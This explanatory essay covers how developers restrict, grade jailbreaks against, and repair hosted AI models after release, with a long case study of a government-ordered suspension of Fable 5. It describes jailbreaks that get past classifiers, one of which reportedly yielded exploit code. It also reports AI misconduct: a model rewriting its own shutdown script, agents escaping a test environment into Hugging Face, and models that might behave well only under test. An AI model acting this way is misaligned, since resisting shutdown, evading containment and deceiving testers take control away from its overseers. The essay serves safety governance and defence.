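# Restricting and repairing a released AI model without withdrawing it

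## Hosted models and the controls around them

Developers release large AI models either as hosted models or as open-weight models. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a partner, such as a cloud company, and people send it requests through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software use the model). The developer keeps the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download them and run a copy on their own machines.

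The developer of a hosted model can keep changing the system after release, which matters because some dangers are discovered only then. The usual worry is uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, for instance in breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Developers reduce this risk with safeguards, which are any measures that keep a model's dangerous capabilities from being used for harm. Some users look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

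In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give that name to any restriction or change that a developer applies to a model after release in response to a danger, from banning one user to shutting the model down. They took the approach from cybersecurity, where teams write response plans before a break-in.

### One request, from arrival to review

Suppose an engineer at a small software firm asks a hosted model to look for security flaws in the firm's code. Her request is legitimate, but an attacker might send nearly the same words about someone else's code. The controls around the model have to account for that similarity.

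Each request arrives with an account name or a key, and the server checks whether that account may use the model at all. The developer can enforce bans and identity checks at this point, as well as trusted access, a programme that gives vetted people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer that already keeps a list of approved users can also use it in an emergency to cut off everybody else. If someone uses the model through a coding tool that another company built on it, the developer may see only that company's account, and tracing the person then requires the company to check identities and share data.

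The server next applies a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account may send in an hour or a day, whatever the requests contain. The limit slows harm that depends on volume, such as the mass production of misinformation, but does little to prevent a single dangerous answer. The engineer will notice it only if she has a lot of code to scan.

The first control to examine the words is a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. When an input classifier flags a request, the server can refuse it or use a fallback, which means sending it to a less capable model. The engineer may well become a false positive, a harmless user whom a safeguard blocks. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a design of about 200 lines of code around an unchanged model. Simple text rules give each request a risk score from 0 to 4 and lower the score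 for innocent phrases such as "kill a process", which to a programmer means stopping a program. A developer facing a graver danger can instead deliberately set the classifier to block a band of requests that are probably harmless. This band is called the safety margin, and the engineer's request could easily fall inside it.

If the request passes, the server joins it to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words. A developer can edit these instructions without changing the model. The *Enmo Safety* software adds safety guidance to them only when the input check has found something, so most harmless requests carry no additional text. The server's settings also determine whether the model can browse the web or call other software, and how much text it can take in at once. A developer can change these settings to switch off a feature for everyone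 or only for some accounts.

The model then answers or refuses. It learns to refuse in training, when human or AI raters reward it for turning down harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes this training as the first line of defence, but one not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. O'Brien and colleagues caution that such training steers a model away from dangerous answers but leaves the underlying ability in place. A jailbreak can therefore still reach that ability. Changing what the model refuses also means changing its weights. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, instead keeps the rules for checking requests and answers in settings outside the model, so its operator can revise them without retraining.

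An output classifier checks the answer before the engineer sees it. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for protecting AI agents (models that carry out tasks through other software), this check is the last point of enforcement and may stop a forbidden reply even after an attack has influenced the agent. The *Enmo Safety* software intervenes only when the request has scored as risky and the reply gives practical instructions. It then replaces the reply with a short refusal and a safe alternative. According to the Gemini paper, separate classifiers on requests and answers are now standard for the most advanced models, but classifiers that read text can add significant delay and computing cost, even for users they never block.

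Finally, the server writes a log. Its contents depend on data retention, which means keeping users' prompts and answers for a set time so that the developer can find misuse. Some customers have zero data retention, under which the developer keeps none. Reviewers later go through the logs, and their findings lead to bans or new rules that apply to later requests. O'Brien and colleagues warn that logs pile up faster than people can read them, so review needs automated tools as well as analysts who understand the application. Review can catch a pattern that no single request reveals, such as one person spreading a harmful project over many innocent-looking questions. A developer that keeps no prompts cannot look for such patterns afterwards and depends much more on the checks that run while a request is in progress.

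Developers use several imperfect checks in series because engineers in other dangerous fields learned not to rely on any single one. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) calls this principle defence in depth and illustrates it with a 1961 accident. An American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Layers around a model can also share a cause of failure, as the two mechanisms disabled by the break-up did, so the number of layers can overstate the protection they give. *Persona Guardrail*, for example, uses the same underlying classifier for requests and answers to simplify maintenance,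 but the classifier may therefore miss the same kinds of content in both.

### The taxonomy of deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues sort twenty measures into five categories, each acting at a different place on the path the engineer's request took.

| Category | An example | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking accounts or internet addresses with a history of misuse | Account check |
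| Access frequency limits | A hard cap on prompts per hour | Rate limit |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering out answers that look like malware or viral genomes | Classifiers, feature settings, the model itself |
| Use-case restrictions | Barring the model from high-stakes applications, with bans for customers who breach the rule | Usage policy, tool settings, later review |
| Shutdown | Pulling the model from the market | Every request |

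The subject here is every measure short of shutdown. The categories describe what a user loses, and they are a poor guide to how quickly a developer can act. For example, output filtering and removing a capability through further training are in the same category, although filtering leaves the model unchanged and further training alters it. The boundaries between categories are also imprecise. Limiting a model's freedom to set its own sub-goals counts as a capability restriction, while limiting its use of outside tools counts as a use-case restriction, but a developer worried about agents would probably want both.

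The case for partial measures is that shutting a model down can break the products that other companies have built on it and send those companies to a competitor, and in some industries people could die. O'Brien and colleagues point to two early withdrawals that were easier because little depended on the models yet. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, which made things up, after three days. A developer that can only shut a model down will hesitate to do so when the model supports a large business. O'Brien and colleagues want finer tools partly so that companies will act earlier, as a precaution. Developers can also combine these tools, for example by blocking ordinary users from retraining a model while letting outside auditors do so.

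Some corrections can fire automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, which suits failures that spread quickly. Others need a person to deliberate, which uses up the grace period, the time a developer allows itself between seeing risk rise and bringing it back down. Many companies have committed to some of this in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies share a set of deployment measures, some of which apply to access and some to the model.

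### Why the danger shows itself late

A developer that discovers an unmeasured dangerous capability in its model has different work to do from one that learns a safeguard on a known capability has failed. If nobody had measured the capability, there may be no classifier trained to detect its misuse and no agreed threshold for acting, so the developer has to impose broad restrictions while it assesses the danger. If a safeguard has failed, the developer has a specific problem to repair, and the urgent question is whether it can do so faster than attackers find new ways through.

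In one scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a company responds to customer requests by raising its model's rate limit, the number of prompts it accepts per hour. The higher limit makes agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour usable, and startups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that political groups have used the agents to destabilise a small country's government, while other agents hunt for trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and keeps it in place for several months while it traces those responsible.

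The other scenario begins with the leak of a rival company's weights. People use the leaked model to develop attacks on the filters of a stronger hosted model, which starts to give out dangerous biological information. Its developer cannot patch the filters quickly enough. The developer considers keeping the service open for approved customers but decides against it because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts. It takes the hosted model down, trains its detection systems against the leaked model, tests the result and restores service. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows that partial measures depend on repairs keeping pace with attacks and on the accounts that stay open being secure.

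Testing before release cannot be relied on to catch either problem, because much of a model's practical ability comes from what people attach to it. After release, researchers and customers connect it to new tools, find better ways of prompting it, and write scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, remember and act over many steps. Earlier tests cover the model only with the tools available at the time. O'Brien and colleagues observe that improvements made after release can arrive quickly compared with the months it takes to develop a base model.

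A test team has limited time and checks only the misuses it has thought of. After release, a very large number of people use the model for all kinds of tasks, and some of them look for ways past its safeguards. Some harms build up slowly or appear only when a model interacts with other systems. O'Brien and colleagues also raise the possibility that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

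Updates are the remaining source, and the one the developer controls most. A company may not repeat its full set of tests for each small improvement to a live model, so several minor changes can add up to a system that nobody has assessed as a whole. Ee and colleagues note that a more powerful model may also show dangerous abilities that its developer would not have predicted from earlier versions.

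### Where the controls stop

Apart from the model's own trained refusals, every control on the engineer's request ran on a server operated by the developer or its partner. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home avoids the account suspensions, rate limits and classifiers on those servers. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but that person can remove them by retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because its restrictions are largely unenforceable for such models.

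Once a model's weights are released, its developer can only recommend controls to those who run it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) accompanies an open-weight release under a permissive licence and recommends many of the controls used with hosted models: moderating requests and answers, confining the model's tools, keeping logs, and having a person review decisions with serious consequences. A responsible company running the model might adopt all of these, but nothing in the download requires anyone to.

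Publishing a model's weights is therefore an important decision in its own right. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which owes much of its popularity to open models, published a risk-management policy on 3 December 2026 that sets out how it intends to make that decision. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy treats hosted service and open-weight release as separate channels with separate approvals, so a model approved for DeepSeek's servers does not automatically qualify for download.

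DeepSeek compares each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that companies offer only as hosted services, separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model weaker than the best open one in an area is L1 there, and DeepSeek may publish its weights after the ordinary safety assessment. A model that equals or beats the best open one but falls short of the leading hosted models is L2, and it needs further risk analysis, mitigation and the approval of an internal ethics committee. A model that matches or exceeds the leading hosted ones is L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company will publish an L3 model's weights only if an assessment finds the remaining risk far enough from the company's red lines, and only with a written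 internal record. Otherwise, Inc. Russia reports, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or limit particular capabilities, and it may still offer the model as a hosted service.

Models being considered for download also have to be tested without the service's filters, because other people will run them that way. ChinaTechNews reports that in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters active and in 40% without them. The article doesn't name the model or give the number of trials, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. If they are roughly right, a downloaded copy would do this about three times as often as a test of the hosted service alone would suggest.

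Measuring against other companies' models makes sense because a weaker release gives attackers little uplift if they can already download something stronger. But the threshold rises whenever a competitor publishes better weights, so a model that needed committee approval one month might pass as L1 the next with no change in its capabilities. The red lines are not firm either, because DeepSeek bases them mainly on expert judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. The ethics committee draws its members from DeepSeek's own management, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary.

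Even so, this is more than most of its peers have disclosed. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety-test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. It also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, a correction made before the weights are released.

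Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that DeepSeek has not closed any particular model. Withholding one would hurt legitimate users, above all firms that run models on their own machines to keep confidential data in-house. It also would not affect models already released. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use and modification, and cloud companies have since offered it independently of DeepSeek. If DeepSeek discovered a serious danger in R1, it could restrict its own website and API and publish a safer version, but every existing copy would keep working as before.

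## Judging how serious a finding is and whether partial measures will do

A developer that still hosts its model can act on a report of danger, so it has to decide how much action the report deserves. Typically, someone has got the model to do something it should have refused and sends a few prompts and answers as proof. The developer does not yet know whether the method works reliably or on other requests, or whether the answers would help an attacker who already has other tools.

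### Reproducing the finding

Staff begin by running the method themselves, more than once and with the exact prompts, on the version of the model that the public uses. Kumari, in *Explained*, relays a warning from Microsoft that a model can answer similar inputs differently, so a prompt that fails once may work after a small change or on a second attempt. Staff also need repeated runs to distinguish a method that works every time from one that works once in fifty tries, because a single screenshot could come from either.

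The next step is to give the same task to other tools. If an older model completes it on a plain request, the jailbreak has exposed a gap in the safeguards but has given an attacker very little they didn't already have. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so a jailbreak that gets a model to run one matters only if the model does it better than those services.

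Staff also have to find out which systems and data the model can access. According to Kumari, Microsoft judges severity by consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. The same technique may produce an offensive paragraph in a chatbot but lead to data theft in an agent connected to customer records. The developer may not know what its business customers have connected to the model, so those customers have to do some of this assessment.

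### Four criteria for grading a jailbreak

Developers had no agreed way to grade how serious a finding was. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed four criteria in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) and later published a fuller draft that applies them to cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. Anthropic promises a definite response only to the most serious jailbreaks. For the rest, a developer has to work out the response from what each criterion measures.

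Capability gain measures how much one successful jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with the tools they already have. The highest score, 4, goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If only an expert could pick out the working answers from the many the model produces, the attacker still has to supply the expertise. If the score is zero, grading stops, and the developer can treat the finding as a routine fault without changing users' access.

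Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. As with DeepSeek's release thresholds, a careless release by one company shifts the baseline for all the others.

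Breadth is the number of targets and kinds of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests in the safety margin, and narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A developer can answer a narrow jailbreak with a targeted block. A targeted block does little against a universal jailbreak because the attacker moves on to the next task, so the developer has to consider switching off a whole capability or cutting off groups of users.

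Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to go from knowing a jailbreak technique to running an attack with it. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in breaking into computers, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. A technique that takes many retries leaves repeated attempts in the logs, and a lower rate limit slows it down. If the technique works on the first prompt, logs and rate limits don't help much, and the developer needs to block the request itself.

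Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It scores zero if finding the technique takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, and it gets the maximum score once the technique is public, so the score can rise overnight even if the model hasn't changed. While the technique is secret, the developer has time to build and test a proper repair. Once it is public, a crude restriction today is probably worth more than a precise one next week.

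Anthropic adds the four scores to place a jailbreak on its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff may raise the result but never lower it. They might raise it when a narrow, unreliable technique has turned up a new critical flaw in widely used software, when several open findings are more serious together, or when no repair is possible soon. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Neither post specifies a level at which a developer should withdraw the model.

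### The industry's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework that closely resembles Anthropic's draft. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each scale roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
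|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, and nobody can adapt the technique to others | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
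| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending on computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum treats capability gain as the most important criterion and lets it limit how much the others count. It also cautions that a score of zero means ordinary usage policies and existing security ratings should deal with the jailbreak, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

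No company is yet known to have adopted the framework. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six member firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), but neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari names one that grades its own findings this way. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026, planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks, and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member, had helped to write it.

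Some graders do not measure a finding against existing tools. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* computes a score out of ten, weighting the share of vendors affected at 25%, the share of models affected at 15%, the ability to redirect the technique to other subjects at 30%, and the average fidelity of the output at 30%. In its worked example, a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and averages 80% fidelity scores 6.95. A technique that works everywhere therefore ranks high, whereas on Anthropic's scale it may rank low if weaker models already provide the same help. A developer deciding whether to restrict its own model needs to know about uplift, while 0DIN's measure of spread is more useful for deciding which technique the whole industry should address first.

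### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic's proposal came out of a dispute with the US government, which had been worried about the company's models since the spring. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to about 40 organisations under Project Glasswing, its programme for companies that maintain critical infrastructure. Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) relays Anthropic's claims that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote 181 working exploits on a task where its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. The day after the announcement, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting with the heads of major banks.

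On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards yet. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

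*Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian article in Компьютерное Обозрение, relays POLITICO's reporting from White House officials that the government first demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. By this account, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused, arguing that the flaw was limited and that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic's posts begin with the order and do not mention this exchange.

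The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models before release. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* carries Bloomberg's account of the text. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason, but cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

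According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive did not require a general shutdown. It took effect at once and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so that night, three days after release, it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer and left its other models running.

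The company's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Fable 5 returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, with access through cloud companies still to follow. The public had been without it for nineteen days. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the episode was the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

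### How serious was the bypass?

The Commerce Department declined to comment on its reasons, so the case for the order has to be inferred. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so only safeguards kept the general public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. Within three days of release, officials had evidence of a way past those safeguards. They could not know whether it was an isolated gap or the first sign of a general weakness, and a foreign intelligence service that had found the same method could have used it while they were still assessing how serious it was.

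In response, Anthropic gave the tasks in the Amazon report to other models. Three of them (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that other public models needed no bypass to find the flaws the company had reviewed, and that testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. By this account, the jailbreak added no capability, which would make the finding CJS-0. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for jailbreaks of that kind, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

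That is relevant evidence, but Anthropic was assessing its own model. It chose the comparison models, ran the tests and wrote the grading scale after the event. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, when investors valued it at more than $900 billion. Its description also changed. On 12 June it wrote of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention an exploit. On 30 June it acknowledged the exploit code and called the behaviour a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. Anthropic's later draft lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block for everyone.

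Weaker models could reproduce what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, but that does not show what the same technique could have produced on harder code. The decisive test would be to try it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability to find such flaws, though its posts do not describe a test of this kind.

Outside assessments help only in part. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor and regards the government's response as excessive, but it admits knowing little of the specifics and relies on the same comparison with weaker models. Anthropic reports that the government's own testers came to rate both the old and the new safeguards very highly. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI ran identical attacks against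 four leading models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the best independent evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were not generally weak, but it dates from July, so FAR.AI may have tested the repaired system rather than the one that alarmed the government.

More outside checks may come through the reporting channel that Anthropic opened after the dispute. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises its terms, which let anyone submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. But the channel pays nothing and accepts only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and most other laboratories exclude jailbreaks from such programmes. If an outsider finds a bypass elsewhere,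 there may be nobody obliged to grade it.

### Without a way to narrow access

However serious the bypass was, Anthropic could not restrict only the users the order covered. It could block individual accounts, but it could not identify every foreign national among the users of a model it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A developer has to build that ability before it needs it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need controls that establish users' nationality.

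Anthropic had chosen the users of Mythos 5 in advance, but that model went down too, probably because a list of approved organisations does not record each employee's citizenship. The list still helped when the government began to ease the restrictions, because officials could approve named organisations for Mythos 5 four days before they lifted the controls on Fable 5.

A nationality check might not have satisfied the government either. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, believes that officials wanted to block everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were the legal tool available. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports his view and an open letter in which dozens of security experts and executives asked the government to lift the restrictions.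 They argued that the cut-off could slow the people who repair software before criminals attack it. Mozilla, for example, had used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous, since the order shut out security staff at allied banks and a nationality check would have let an American criminal through.

### When partial measures are not enough

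A developer cannot restrict only the dangerous users unless it can identify them, and the usual signs are getting weaker. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled of these users used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because the model could supply expertise that the user lacked. Users were no more or less dangerous for working through a chat window, an API or a coding tool.

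The stage of the attack at which people used AI was a better guide to their risk. Higher-risk users tended to use it for the harder work, and only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. This sign can help in deciding whom to ban, but it appears too late to help in deciding whom to admit. The sample also included only accounts that Anthropic had caught, so the figures don't cover the attackers it missed.

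Even then, the developer may not have to withdraw the model, because it can block the dangerous capability for everybody. Anthropic does this with what it calls high-risk dual use, which is work that both attackers and security professionals do, such as trying to break into a system, which professionals do to test a client's defences. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to refuse such work until the company can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. This deprives professionals of a useful tool, but everyone can still use the rest of the model.

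Blocking a capability depends on classifiers and trained refusals, so it fails when a universal jailbreak gets past both. The developer can patch individual prompts, but attackers can keep writing new ones. If the developer has no general repair and cannot limit the model to users it trusts, taking the model down is the only measure that still works. Withdrawal is warranted only if the model gives attackers a real capability gain over free tools. Otherwise, the jailbreak is embarrassing, but withdrawing the model would harm its users far more than it would hinder attackers.

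FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole field depends on the weakest advanced model attackers can reach. If a rival model is as capable and easier to break, shutting down a model mostly sends attackers to the rival. That weakens the case for one company acting alone and is a reason to warn other developers at the same time.

When harm is already under way, a developer may need to act before it has finished grading the finding. If staff can trace the harm to a handful of accounts, bans may stop it, provided the attackers cannot simply open new ones. If staff cannot trace it, the attack continues while they reproduce and grade the finding. Anthropic has committed to act once it has confirmed the severity, which still puts grading before action, although it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. During an attack on a power grid, a developer with no quick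 way to block the people responsible would do better to suspend the model first and grade the finding afterwards, because it can restore the model later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after nineteen days, but cannot undo a blackout in a hospital.

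## What safety frameworks and laws require after release

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under a government order. Without such an order, a developer's response to a danger depends on its own judgement, its promises and the law. Large developers set out their promises in safety frameworks, public documents about how they manage the most serious risks, and some laws now require them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a good deal about reporting dangers to regulators or the public, but much less about restricting or repairing their models.

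### Released models in the frameworks

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model open to the public on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, so a model stays under review for as long as it is in use. The company sets out what it knows about each model's dangerous abilities, which safeguards are in place, how well they work and how much risk remains, then explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss important changes to its safeguards since the last report, even temporary ones.

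The policy covers a narrower range of dangers. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has thresholds for four: helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, helping a well-funded team make new ones, sabotage by an AI system, and the automation of research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 does not cross any, although Anthropic may cover further dangers in a Risk Report.

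OpenAI makes its promises in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to capabilities that could cause severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets the law in California and the European Union. The latter applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI's measure of severity is a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

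OpenAI's staff may reassess a model at any time after release. They treat a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. For harmful manipulation, the company expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

The Preparedness Framework, the older of the two documents, is due for revision. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. That August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would change the framework accordingly. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its training safeguards. The posts of 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's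 *Safety* page include no new version of the Preparedness Framework, so the April 2025 text probably still applies.

### Promises to act

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic does name partial measures, promising to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls that exempt trusted users from the classifiers, and a continual search for new jailbreaks, partly through rewards to outsiders who find one. If a jailbreak weakened the classifiers, Anthropic would have to restore them to at least their earlier strength. It sets no deadline for this and says it cannot guarantee that the protections will always suffice against attackers who keep adapting.

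Anthropic may also depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report as long as it tracks and reports the change, usually in the next report. It commits to making a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from raising the risk significantly, which leaves more room for temporary ones. This flexibility is useful in an emergency, when staff may need to replace a safeguard quickly. But it also means that the company can weaken a safeguard and still meet its commitment by reporting the change.

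Anthropic came closer to a repair procedure in October 2024, in plans that it called non-binding and that remain on its policy history page (Anthropic, 2026). Under these plans, staff start work on a patch when a classifier that reviews answers after the fact, or an outside researcher, finds a new jailbreak. If they cannot apply a patch at once, they change the model's prompting to reinforce its limits. They then retrain the classifiers and test them against the new technique, while people review the difficult cases. The order makes sense, since a prompt change can give staff time to make a proper repair, but the plans set no time limits.

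Anthropic has weakened its promise to hold a model back altogether. Until February 2026, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now promises to delay development and deployment only for models capable enough to automate AI research, and only when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

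Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is some reason not to withdraw a model, because users can move to a less careful rival, as FAR.AI also argued. It is a much weaker reason not to add a classifier or switch off one feature, which would drive away far fewer customers. Competition therefore doesn't explain why the policy has no deadline for partial measures.

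OpenAI's clearest rule is that it does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. For dangers that appear later, the company has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it describes in outline. Reports may come from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge how severe the incident is, and response teams investigate it and contain it "if necessary". Longer-term repairs follow after the investigation. The outline does not give the severity levels or any response times.

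日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives more detail from a document that OpenAI published on 18 November. Once a model is public, the company relies partly on classifiers and partly on later investigations, in which AI agents and staff look for misuse across several accounts. It also reserves its strongest cyber and life-science capabilities for vetted users, through trusted-access programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind. If a safeguard fails, OpenAI promises to investigate whether or not anyone was harmed, but to disclose the failure only where it considers that possible and appropriate. The report mentions no promise to restrict the model while OpenAI investigates.

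*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an older forum critique, argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state how certain the company must be that a safeguard works, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". After a jailbreak, staff could have used such a standard to judge whether the damaged safeguard was still good enough.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose the same risk, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

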